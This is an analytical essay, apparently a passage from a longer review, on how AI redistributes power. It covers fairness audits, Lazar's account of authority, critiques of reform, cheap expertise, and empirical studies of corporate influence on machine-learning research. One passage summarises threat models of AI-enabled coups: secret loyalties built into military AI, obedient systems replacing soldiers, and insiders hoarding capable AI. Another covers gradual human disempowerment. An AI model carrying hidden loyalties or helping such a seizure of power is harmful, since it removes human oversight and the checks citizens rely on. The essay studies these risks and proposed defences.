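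Better predictions might help disadvantaged groups even without a fairness rule. Kleinberg and colleagues report that if New York City judges used an algorithm to rank defendants by risk and detained the riskiest first, the city could in principle jail 42 per cent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine of every ten inmates, would benefit most. The city could also use the same ranking to jail as many people as before and reduce crime instead. The algorithm makes this trade-off visible, but people still have to choose between fewer inmates and less crime.

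Reformers have since improved their methods. An analyst who suspects discrimination usually compares people who are alike in everything on record except race. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can hide the discrimination. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because the unfair requirement was about education.

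Jung and colleagues instead estimate how strong the legitimate reason for each decision was, then compare people of different races for whom it was equally strong. They applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk someone they believed to be carrying a weapon, and they frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped and 57 per cent of the Black people. The usual comparison reduced this 13-point gap to 3 or 4 points. Among people who were equally likely to have a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. The usual comparison had adjusted for factors such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but hardly predicted a weapon. The gap remained large even when Jung and colleagues assumed big errors in their risk estimates.

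These officers were human, so good records may matter more to reformers than algorithms do. The comparison was possible only because the police had to fill in a standard form after every stop. Kleinberg and colleagues would probably agree, since they warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect if builders of algorithms don't have to keep their data. Investigators also have very little to work with when a software firm keeps its formula secret.

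### Ends, procedures and authority

A bank could pass every test of this kind and still have too much power over a town. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over others is greater when its effects are stronger, when they reach more parts of a person's life and when more people are subject to it. Automated systems tend to increase all three. A lender who can disable a borrower's car on the day she misses a payment has more power over her than one who has to send a debt collector. When the head of the company that sells COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, chooses a definition of fairness, he affects thousands of cases in many places.

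Lazar thinks that such power needs a justification even when people use it well, because it threatens individual freedom, equality between citizens and collective control of society. He sets standards for the ends power serves, how people exercise it and who may exercise it. The bank must use its score for good ends, such as sound loans. Its procedures must be fair, which means treating similar applicants alike, explaining decisions and letting people challenge them. Whoever makes the rules must also have the authority to do so. Audits help with ends and procedures, but no audit could show that a software firm has the right to set the terms of credit for a whole country.

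Lazar's best example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps would probably have worked best alongside human contact tracers, with some loss of privacy. Google and Apple controlled the phones' software, and they chose a decentralised design that could not support the human tracers' work. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and health, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision.

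Lazar agrees with reformers only in part. He thinks today's technology companies fall far short of these standards, and he calls life on their platforms "digital feudalism". But he takes the standards from liberal democracy and the rule of law, so he wants to apply existing principles to AI rather than create a different kind of society. He also uses the word "power" only for agents such as people and companies, though he grants that social structures often determine who has power over whom. A critic could reply that structures explain most of why the poorer district stays poor.

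### What reform leaves in place

Even if the audits work and the score is accurate, the bank still refuses more people in the poorer district because they earn less. In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko calls the usual approach to AI ethics conservative in the sense that it seeks equal treatment under existing institutions.

Zajko objects to the word "bias" because it covers two different complaints. One is that a system is inaccurate, which engineers can often fix with better data. The other is that a system accurately reproduces something undesirable, and in that case calling it biased doesn't specify what would be better. He points out that a world without bias could be one in which predatory lenders target everyone equally.

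Zajko's main example is Indigenous people in Canada. An algorithm might prevent an employer from rejecting an applicant because of her ethnicity, but it would do nothing about generations of inferior schooling and health care or the loss of land. Zajko argues that equal treatment can even be part of the problem, because treating everyone simply as a Canadian citizen amounts to assimilation for peoples who want to recover their own institutions. He wants designers to name the structure that produces an inequality, in this case settler colonialism, and to say what they would like to replace it with.

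Zajko concedes that radical change can be dangerous and that some of the existing order is worth keeping. His labels also fit some cases badly. If New York jailed 42 per cent fewer people, it would keep the same courts and jails, but the change would hardly seem conservative to the people released. His charge fits the study of police stops better. Jung and colleagues compared only people the police had already stopped, so they could show that officers frisked too many of the Black pedestrians, but not whether the police should have stopped half a million people a year.

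Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, put much of her argument into the title of a 2020 article in *Nature*: *Don't Ask If Artificial Intelligence Is Good or Fair, Ask How It Shifts Power*. Any company can call its product good or fair, but it is harder to be vague about who gains power over whom. A bank's credit-scoring software may be fairer than the loan officers it replaced and still shift power from applicants, who could argue with a loan officer, to the firm that makes the software. Even after answering Kalluri's question, we still have to judge whether the shift is bad. A program that helps tax inspectors find hidden fortunes gives the state more power over the rich, and many critics of AI would welcome it.

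Mitra, who distinguished the liberal and critical frames in research on search engines, thinks that companies take over fairness research and strip it of its critical meaning. Researchers can't make a company use their methods, and those in power fund and publicise the work that doesn't threaten them. He sees little evidence that the main search engines have used fairness research in ways that serve social justice. Like Keyes and Creel, he worries that fairness work means collecting more data about marginalised groups, and adds that a hostile government could use the data to target them. This is a serious difficulty for Kleinberg and colleagues, who want some algorithms to be given data on race and builders to keep the data. Having an independent body hold the data could make abuse less likely, but a determined government could still seize it.

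Mitra would judge fairness and transparency by whether they bring society closer to being free of domination. He wants researchers to build public search services, join unions, and refuse some work, such as advertising that uses generative AI to manipulate opinion.

A goal this definite can conflict with democracy. Mitra argues that an anti-racist and a white supremacist article about the civil rights movement don't deserve equal exposure. He wants communities to deliberate about such cases instead of leaving them to a platform's owners. But he also hopes the field will unify around the critical frame, which he describes as anti-capitalist and abolitionist, among other things. It is unclear what he would say to a community that chose markets and more police after deliberating. Reformers can accept that outcome more easily because they don't require everyone to agree on what a good society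 is.

### Cheap expertise

Most of these arguments concern power over other people. Supporters of wider access care more about what people can do for themselves, which Lazar calls "power to". A refused applicant who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant can ask a chatbot what the law entitles her to and have it draft her appeal. She gains more than a rich man who uses the same model but already has both. Lazar himself mentions the promise of language models "to radically empower people who currently cannot afford access to professional expertise", provided their abilities prove robust. Those abilities have improved a great deal since he wrote.

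The economist David Autor made a fuller case in his 2024 paper *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. He argued that AI could let workers with less training make more of the decisions that doctors, lawyers and engineers are well paid to make. Nurse practitioners in the United States already diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, which used to be doctors' work. With good software, more people could move into jobs like theirs, and patients would pay less. Productivity experiments in which novices gained more than experts support this idea. Autor called it a possibility, not a forecast, and expected users to need some basic training, just as a nail gun is useful to a roofer but dangerous to an amateur.

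Supporters of wider access also count on competition. If several companies sell similar models, none can charge much or dictate terms, so most of the benefit goes to users. Open-weight models reduce companies' control further because anyone can download them. A residents' association could run one on its own computer and adapt it to local credit law, and no company could then raise the price, read the association's questions or withdraw the model. This helps only if such models are good enough to compete with whatever the bank is using.

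Critics reply that access to AI doesn't give people control over decisions. An applicant can use AI to write a better appeal to a bank, but the bank still decides, and it can use AI to answer a thousand appeals in an afternoon. Lazar adds that AI in general gives more power to people who have access to it, and that most of them already have advantages. The company behind a chatbot also gains power over its users. It decides which requests the chatbot will refuse, usually with no way for users to appeal, and what the chatbot mentions can influence what people believe.

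The objection that wider access to AI changes nothing important is much stronger for some uses than for others. In a lawsuit or a competition for jobs, one side's gain is the other's loss, so it matters who has the better AI. But a woman who learns from a chatbot that her symptoms need urgent treatment is better off regardless of who owns it, and her neighbour can get the same advice without making her worse off. Critics who raise this objection overlook how many people have never been able to ask a doctor a follow-up question.

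Autor's hope depends on AI helping workers rather than replacing them. If software can do the nurse practitioner's whole job, patients may still get cheap care, but she loses her salary.

### When nobody needs the workers or the soldiers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because economies and governments need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages, so companies produce what workers want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders.

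If AI does all this work more cheaply, those reasons weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it has less need to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

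Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, because people would then depend on a state that no longer relied on them. They see the same problem with governments protecting people from harmful AI content, because officials would gain more control over what citizens read and hear. In the milder outcome they describe, people remain rich but have less and less influence. In the worst, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, and humanity may die out. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

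*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster and more deliberate route to concentrated power. People who want to seize power need help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. With advanced AI, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and hack better than anyone who might stop them.

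In both accounts, leaders become dangerous because they no longer need other people's labour and cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors worry about someone who controls AI very well, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think rulers and owners may lose power too, as they hand over more decisions than they can follow. Making AI obedient would not prevent gradual disempowerment, and it could make a coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI companies to build systems that refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the best systems among several parties. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, so that societies notice when human influence declines.

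*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This describes what the systems do and doesn't imply that machines have minds. The paper proposes extending the separation of powers so that each of the four can check the others. One danger is that companies could blame their machines for decisions that people made. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, warns that organisations that describe AI in human terms may overstate its independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. Lazar suggests that a system exercises power itself if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. The bank's score doesn't meet this test, because the bank could switch it off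 at any time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If people's institutions were decaying badly, the supply of chips, electricity and investment might suffer too. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the economy could boom while people lose influence over it. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil states, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them, although Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes them heavily.

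These writers agree with the anti-capitalist critics that companies use their wealth to influence governments, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example. They differ most over workers. The critics describe workers whom companies exploit, such as the Kenyans who label data. Those workers have some leverage because they can strike while companies still need them. Kulveit and colleagues fear a time when companies no longer need workers and strikes have no effect. The two sides also disagree about who would gain power. The critics expect today's owners and governments to become stronger, while these writers think a coup using AI could put a company's chief executive, or an official with access to the AI systems, above a president.

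### Whether future risks distract from present harms

Many critics think talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by drawing attention away from what AI is doing now. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

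Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the premises of this argument, which are that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, and that it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but so did many academics and politicians. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, so readers have a reason to check the paper's argument carefully, though not to reject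 it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number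 of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries. But critics are mainly concerned about what legislators, editors and grantmakers pay attention to. Bachrach and Baratz would have called this control of the agenda. A regulator can neglect credit scores while the public still worries about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the questions about funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Settling the matter would require comparing the money and official time spent on present harms before and after 2023 with what would have been spent on them anyway.

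Some researchers reject the choice between addressing AI's present harms and its future risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a recommendation system that spreads distrust of doctors does harm today and could make the next pandemic deadlier. People on both sides also worry about power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Power centralisation came second, picked by 23.5 per cent of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. The survey result doesn't show whether the experts feared existing companies or a future coup.

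The charge of distraction is weaker against gradual disempowerment than against stories of a sudden machine takeover. A union agreement that limits automated dismissals protects workers now and helps them keep their bargaining power later. Present and future concerns can still compete for resources, because an inspector who spends the year looking for hidden loyalties in military software can't also check the bank's score.

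### What each view predicts

Few of these writers make explicit predictions, but their arguments imply different answers about whose interests research serves, who gains when people use AI, who controls it and whether collective alternatives can work. Some of the answers overlap. Growing control by the largest companies, for example, would fit both the anti-capitalist account and an early stage of new concentration. It would count against the wider-access view, and also against the reform view if it happened despite strict laws.

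| View | Research | Use | Control | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI serves its owners** | Funders steer it towards large, central systems that they can charge for | Owners and employers gain most, and workers and people whom AI scores bear the costs | A few companies and states tighten their hold and shape the rules | Collective projects stay small unless law or public money protects them |
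| **AI is hierarchical by nature** | It produces better ways to sort and manage people | Officials and employers gain, and everyone else becomes less secure | Hierarchy continues under any owner | Democratic versions of AI fail, and only a different kind of computing works |
| **Relational and decolonial** | It tests systems alone and misses their effects on communities | Systems that do well in tests harm people whose knowledge the designers lacked | People far from the effects set the goals | Projects do better when the people affected help to design them and can reject them |
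| **Reform** | It produces audits and fairness methods that institutions adopt | Unjustified gaps shrink where the law requires records and tests | Courts and regulators can make even the largest companies comply | Good regulation achieves most of what collective ownership promises |
| **Wider access** | Competition makes AI cheaper and more useful to ordinary people | People who had the least expertise gain most | Rivals and open-weight models keep any company from dominating | Small groups succeed by building on cheap or open models |
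| **New concentration** | It aims increasingly at AI that replaces people, including researchers | People may gain at first, then lose their bargaining power | Power goes to whoever commands the most capable AI, or to AI itself | Groups that rely on human effort lose to automated rivals unless governments act together |

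## Evidence on whose interests AI research serves

The anti-capitalist critics expect funders to steer research towards large, central systems. If the critics are right, this should show in what researchers study and how they judge which methods are better. Scholars have looked for evidence of such influence in published papers, patents and acknowledgements.

### How a method brings its own tests

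Suppose a simple table of points predicts loan defaults better than a large neural network when both have 500 past loans to learn from, but worse when they have five million. A contest that gives every entrant five million loans will favour the network, and a credit union with 500 borrowers will learn little from the result.

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that something similar happened to the whole field. Researchers often commit to one type of model, such as neural networks or decision trees. They work on the problems it handles badly, try to fix it before trying anything else, and build the tools it needs. Their commitment also affects what they consider a good test.

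The main example is ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 the only neural network in the contest had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best program of the previous two years. By 2014 nearly every entrant used a neural network. Yet such networks had won four other vision contests shortly before without causing much excitement, and they were still poor at causal and logical reasoning. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet mattered more because it was so large. In 2010 it had nearly 1.5 million images, while an older contest had about 20,000. When its creators presented it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects before mastering one. After 2012 many researchers took the value of huge data sets for granted. The computing power behind the leading results, which had doubled about every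 two years, began to double about every three and a half months.

These are observations, except for the explanation by size, which is a reasonable guess. Dotan and Milli infer from them that ImageNet couldn't show neural networks to be better in general, because anyone who accepted a data-rich test had already accepted conditions that favour neural networks. They also argue that a method needing expensive chips and vast amounts of data carries a political value, the centralisation of power, because few people can afford it and the rest come to depend on those who can. They would say so even if the chips became cheap, and they compare the chips to a genetically modified rice that makes people rely on its suppliers at any price.

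Dotan and Milli's inference about tests was stronger when they made it than it is now. Tests that favoured neural networks can't explain why the networks later became good at mathematics and logical reasoning, where they had been weak. Researchers bet that scale would improve the networks, and it did. But this reply considers only what the systems can do. Dotan and Milli mention a proposal from the Allen Institute for AI to report accuracy as a function of the computation used, and by that standard the credit union's table of points might still do better. The inference about power depends on whether a method that used less computation would have worked and on who now depends on whom, and the history of the tests can't settle either question.

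Researchers adopted expensive methods because neural networks outperformed the alternatives. Nothing in this history suggests that they did so because they pictured intelligence as a rational agent.

### What influential papers praise

Abeba Birhane, who advocates relational ethics, and Pratyusha Kalluri, who asks how AI shifts power, worked with colleagues on *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), a study of the standards researchers express in their papers. They selected the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property presented as desirable.

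Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation to new data or tasks in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and another 17 per cent named one without explaining how the work would meet it. Only 4 per cent rigorously connected the work to a societal need. Ninety-eight per cent did not mention possible harm, although some of the papers were about identifying people in images or swapping faces.

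Two annotators read each of 40 papers and agreed on individual values 87 per cent of the time. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people who rarely mark anything will often agree by chance. A measure called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 76 per cent agreement, for example, then 87 per cent covers 11 of the remaining 24 points, a kappa of about 0.46. The team's kappa for values was 0.45, which they call moderate. Agreement was higher on how well papers justified their work by a social need (0.60) and whether they discussed harm (0.79). The figures of 68 and 98 per cent are therefore more reliable than the exact count for any disputed value, though few people would dispute that machine-learning researchers value performance.

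Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define these values in ways that centralise power. Performance usually means accuracy averaged over all cases, so a model can score well while failing a small group. The usual tests also rely on large data sets, which favours organisations that can collect and process them. Only 15 per cent of the papers that cited efficiency as a value also cited low resource needs. Many authors presented efficiency as a way to train larger models, and none gave evidence that it would help people with little computing power.

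The annotators' agreement doesn't extend to this conclusion. Two people can agree that the words "our method is faster" praise efficiency and still disagree about who will benefit. One paper in the sample reports a model that has 8.4 times fewer parameters than its rival and runs 6.1 times faster. A rich company could use it to serve more customers, and a student could run it on a cheap computer. To find out which happened more, somebody would have to track how people use the methods.

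The team also chose the most cited papers because they influence the field, not because they are typical. It did not compare them with papers in other subjects. Influential papers in pure mathematics probably contain little about society too, and few people would conclude from this that mathematicians serve the powerful.

In the same study, the share of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. The share with any corporate tie, which also includes papers that companies funded, rose from 45 to 79 per cent. Companies are more prominent among these influential papers than at the conferences as a whole. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, whom Birhane and colleagues cite, found corporate authors on 30 per cent of all ICML papers and 35 per cent of all NeurIPS papers in 2019.

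Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 for terms about social impact and found them no less common in industry papers than in academic ones. A word search can't distinguish a serious discussion from a passing remark. Still, if companies were the reason researchers ignore society, their own papers should mention social impact less, so the result suggests that the whole profession shares the neglect, as Dignum and the relational critics would expect.

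### What has changed since 2019

NeurIPS has since begun requiring authors to consider the broader impact of their work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the conference's 2024 checklist, on which authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Repeating Birhane's count today would probably turn up many more mentions of harm, but some would be there only because of the checklist.

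Two papers on the inner workings of language models differ in how they describe their societal impact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) says its authors do not believe the work has direct societal impacts. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls its own impact negligible but acknowledges clear potential for harm in the wider field, which it discusses in its appendices. The conference permits both answers because it expects many papers to be foundational. Two papers are too few to show which answer is more common.

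Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on papers from 2023 or later. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In AI fields such as computer vision, researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found. But researchers in operating systems and computer architecture also stressed performance and efficiency, so these values may come from engineering in general more than from anything specific to AI or its funders.

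Over the ten years, AI researchers expressed seven of the ten values more often. The ten include fairness and societal implications, but Jiang and colleagues don't say whether either is among the seven, so the increase may not reflect more concern for society. They suggest that researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. Abstracts are also a poor place to look for social concern, because Birhane and colleagues found most mentions of real-world uses in introductions.

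### From computer vision to surveillance patents

Kalluri, Agnew, Birhane and three others tried to trace how research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, is used. They took patents as a record of what people wanted to do with the research. Their paper, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), links more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

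The team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, usually about their bodies or faces. They then searched all the patents for words that suggest surveillance. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold between those decades.

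*Nature*'s press release, on the Nature Asia website, confirms the 90 and 86 per cent and the fivefold rise for the published version. The shares of 50 and 79 per cent come from the 2023 version. The researchers' wording also became more careful. They had earlier written "surveillance patents", but in a passage quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025), they write "surveillance-enabling patents".

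Much of the fivefold rise reflects the growth of patenting. Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, so the number of surveillance-linked papers would have risen 3.5 times even if their share had stayed at half. The trend ends with papers from 2017 because the team excluded later ones, which inventors had too little time to cite.

The list of words is the weakest part of the method. It contains "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "face", "man", "office", "street" and "ad", which can appear in phrases such as "on the other hand" or "the face of a cube". The team inspected ten patents for each word and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store", but a single match anywhere in a long document is still weak evidence. A paper also needs only one matching patent to count. If each patent had a 30 per cent chance of containing a listed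 word, a paper cited by four patents would have a 76 per cent chance of counting. The figure of 79 per cent therefore probably overestimates how much vision research contributes to surveillance. The rise from 50 per cent is harder to dismiss, because false matches would produce it only if they had become more common, for instance because patents had grown longer.

The 90 per cent figure comes from close reading, so the list of words doesn't affect it. But it includes a broad category called "human spaces", which covers homes, offices and roads. A program that identifies the furniture in a photograph of an office belongs in this category. Without the category, the shares fall to 72 per cent of papers and 70 per cent of patents, still a large majority of each.

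More importantly, the researchers define surveillance without regard to its purpose, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. By this definition, a car that detects a pedestrian in order to brake is conducting surveillance, as is a camera that follows a protester. The researchers would answer that data collected for one purpose often serves another. They looked for systems that leave people in full control of the data about them, and found none among the 200 documents.

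Both the trend and the close reading cover only papers that patents cite. There is more reason to patent a way to recognise returning customers than a way to count penguins from the air, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for vision research in general. Inventors also cite some papers as background without using their methods.

Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft as the institution whose research contributes most to surveillance, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All three publish so much that they would be near the top of almost any such list. A more informative finding is that at 74 per cent of institutions, most of the patented papers had links to surveillance patents, though the word list includes so many common words that a majority is not surprising. Universities and companies followed the same pattern.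 This fits the broader version of the critics' argument, in which research serves whoever can use it to watch and manage people, better than the version in which corporate money leads scientists astray.

The team also accuses the field of hiding what it does by calling people "objects". The text of one paper on classifying objects never mentions people, but the tiny labels in a figure include "person sitting". In computer vision, an object is anything a program can pick out of a picture, so researchers may use the word for convenience rather than to hide anything. Either way, someone who searched the text for mentions of people would miss the paper.

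### Who pays, and whose models researchers use

Few papers at leading AI conferences acknowledge company funding. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten such conferences. The share acknowledging money from a company rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These counts are lower than Birhane's partly because they exclude papers whose only tie to a company is that an author works there, and authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a grant or free computing time. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that the share fell after 2020 because companies were publishing on their own, as OpenAI and Meta did with their reports on GPT-4 and LLaMA. None of these studies covers research that companies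 keep secret.

The researchers' figures hardly support their further claim that company-funded work is more insular. Company-funded papers cite one another about 2 per cent more than average, but the excess is larger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. Company-funded papers direct 77 per cent of their citations to the ten fields they cite most, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for those with none. By this measure, company money narrows the range of research only slightly, if at all.

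The difference in influence is larger. The median company-funded paper has 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Even so, the correlation between type of funding and citations is only 0.133, which means that funding accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. (Gnewuch and colleagues put it at 13.3 per cent, but one has to square the correlation.)

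Researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. Of these papers, 87 involved at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on large amounts of data, and nearly all such models came from industry. Most of the important 2022 works that the papers built on also had an industry author, compared with 13.3 per cent of that year's papers in the field's main archive.

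That comparison exaggerates the companies' importance. It counts any paper with at least one industry author as an industry paper, and by that rule 44 of the 100 sampled papers were industry papers themselves. Researchers also naturally build on work from leading conferences. But the evidence that researchers rely on pre-trained models doesn't depend on the comparison. A doctoral student who downloads a company's model avoids a training cost her university could never have paid, but she has to work with the data and languages the company chose. If the company kept the training data secret, she can't check what the model learned from.

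Aitken and colleagues also found signs of the pressure that Dotan and Milli describe. The 100 papers contained 73 claims of a new record on some test. One university team claimed a record although its scores were on average 18.8 per cent worse than earlier results. Aitken and colleagues considered the method new and worth publishing, but its inventors seem to have thought that novelty wouldn't be enough.

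### Research on the ethics of AI

Capture, in which an industry steers the research about it, would do the most damage among the people whose job is to criticise it. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 59 per cent of papers on ethical and societal questions in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Mohamed Abdalla, who also worked on the EMNLP study, and Moustafa Abdalla have compared these companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry.

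Money can influence even honest researchers. Hagendorff and Meding point to studies showing that small gifts measurably affect doctors' decisions, although doctors believe they don't. Medical journals therefore require authors to disclose their interests. In machine learning, 15 to 20 per cent of purely academic papers included thanks to a company, but only three of the more than 10,000 papers examined contained a conflict-of-interest statement. Disclosure is a limited remedy, because it can make readers trust a biased expert more, and the expert may then feel free to exaggerate.

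A financial tie gives a company an opportunity to influence research, but it doesn't show that the company succeeded. Showing that would require comparing the conclusions of ethicists with and without such ties, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. Any capture is also incomplete. Aitken and colleagues cite work by Young, Katell and Krafft on corporate capture and conflicts of interest in peer review at the main conference on fairness in computing, but the same conference published Dotan and Milli's argument and Birhane's study of values. Companies may not mind such papers as long as most ethicists write about making scores fairer and few write about who owns the scores, which is close to Mitra's complaint about fairness research.

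### Whether companies pick winners or make them

Hagendorff and Meding found that industry researchers published on fashionable topics about two years before academics did, and that industry papers from 2015 had been cited far more often than academic ones. Companies' presence in highly cited research may show good judgment, since a company that wants useful technology has good reason to support the most promising science. Some citations of industry research are deserved because the work is useful to other researchers. For example, Meta made PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building neural networks, available to everyone, and people who use it cite it.

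The critics can explain the same facts differently. If a company enters a field early and gives away tools and models, others will follow because the work has become cheap and reviewers know the topic. The topic then collects citations and looks as if it had been promising all along. Citation counts can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true. Face recognition, for example, was both a scientific success and a product that police forces wanted to buy.

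Better evidence would come from cases in which funding varies independently of scientific promise. When a company closes a laboratory because its advertising revenue has fallen, the laboratory's ideas are no less promising. If university researchers then drop the topic too, even where the work is inexpensive, they were probably following the company. A government could also distribute computing time by lottery among qualified applicants and see whether the winners choose different questions from the losers. If the winners kept studying what companies study, the reply about fruitful science would be much stronger. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields in which industry has been more and less involved, which would be easier to arrange but harder to interpret, since companies are drawn to promising subfields.

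One could also compare equally hard problems that differ in how profitable they are to solve. Gnewuch and colleagues mention drug companies, which can neglect the needs of people on low incomes. In AI, much the same mathematics could help a bank predict which borrowers will default and help refused borrowers find mistakes in the bank's decisions. If researchers had written a hundred times as many papers on the bank's problem as on the borrowers', scientific promise would not explain the difference well.

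## Evidence on who gains and loses when AI is used

People with little power may benefit from the use of AI even if researchers mostly develop what companies and governments want. Some organisations that have used AI kept records of what then happened to people. These records relate to different meanings of "reinforce", because some concern the size of a gap between groups and others concern how easily people could contest a decision.

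### Welfare in the Netherlands

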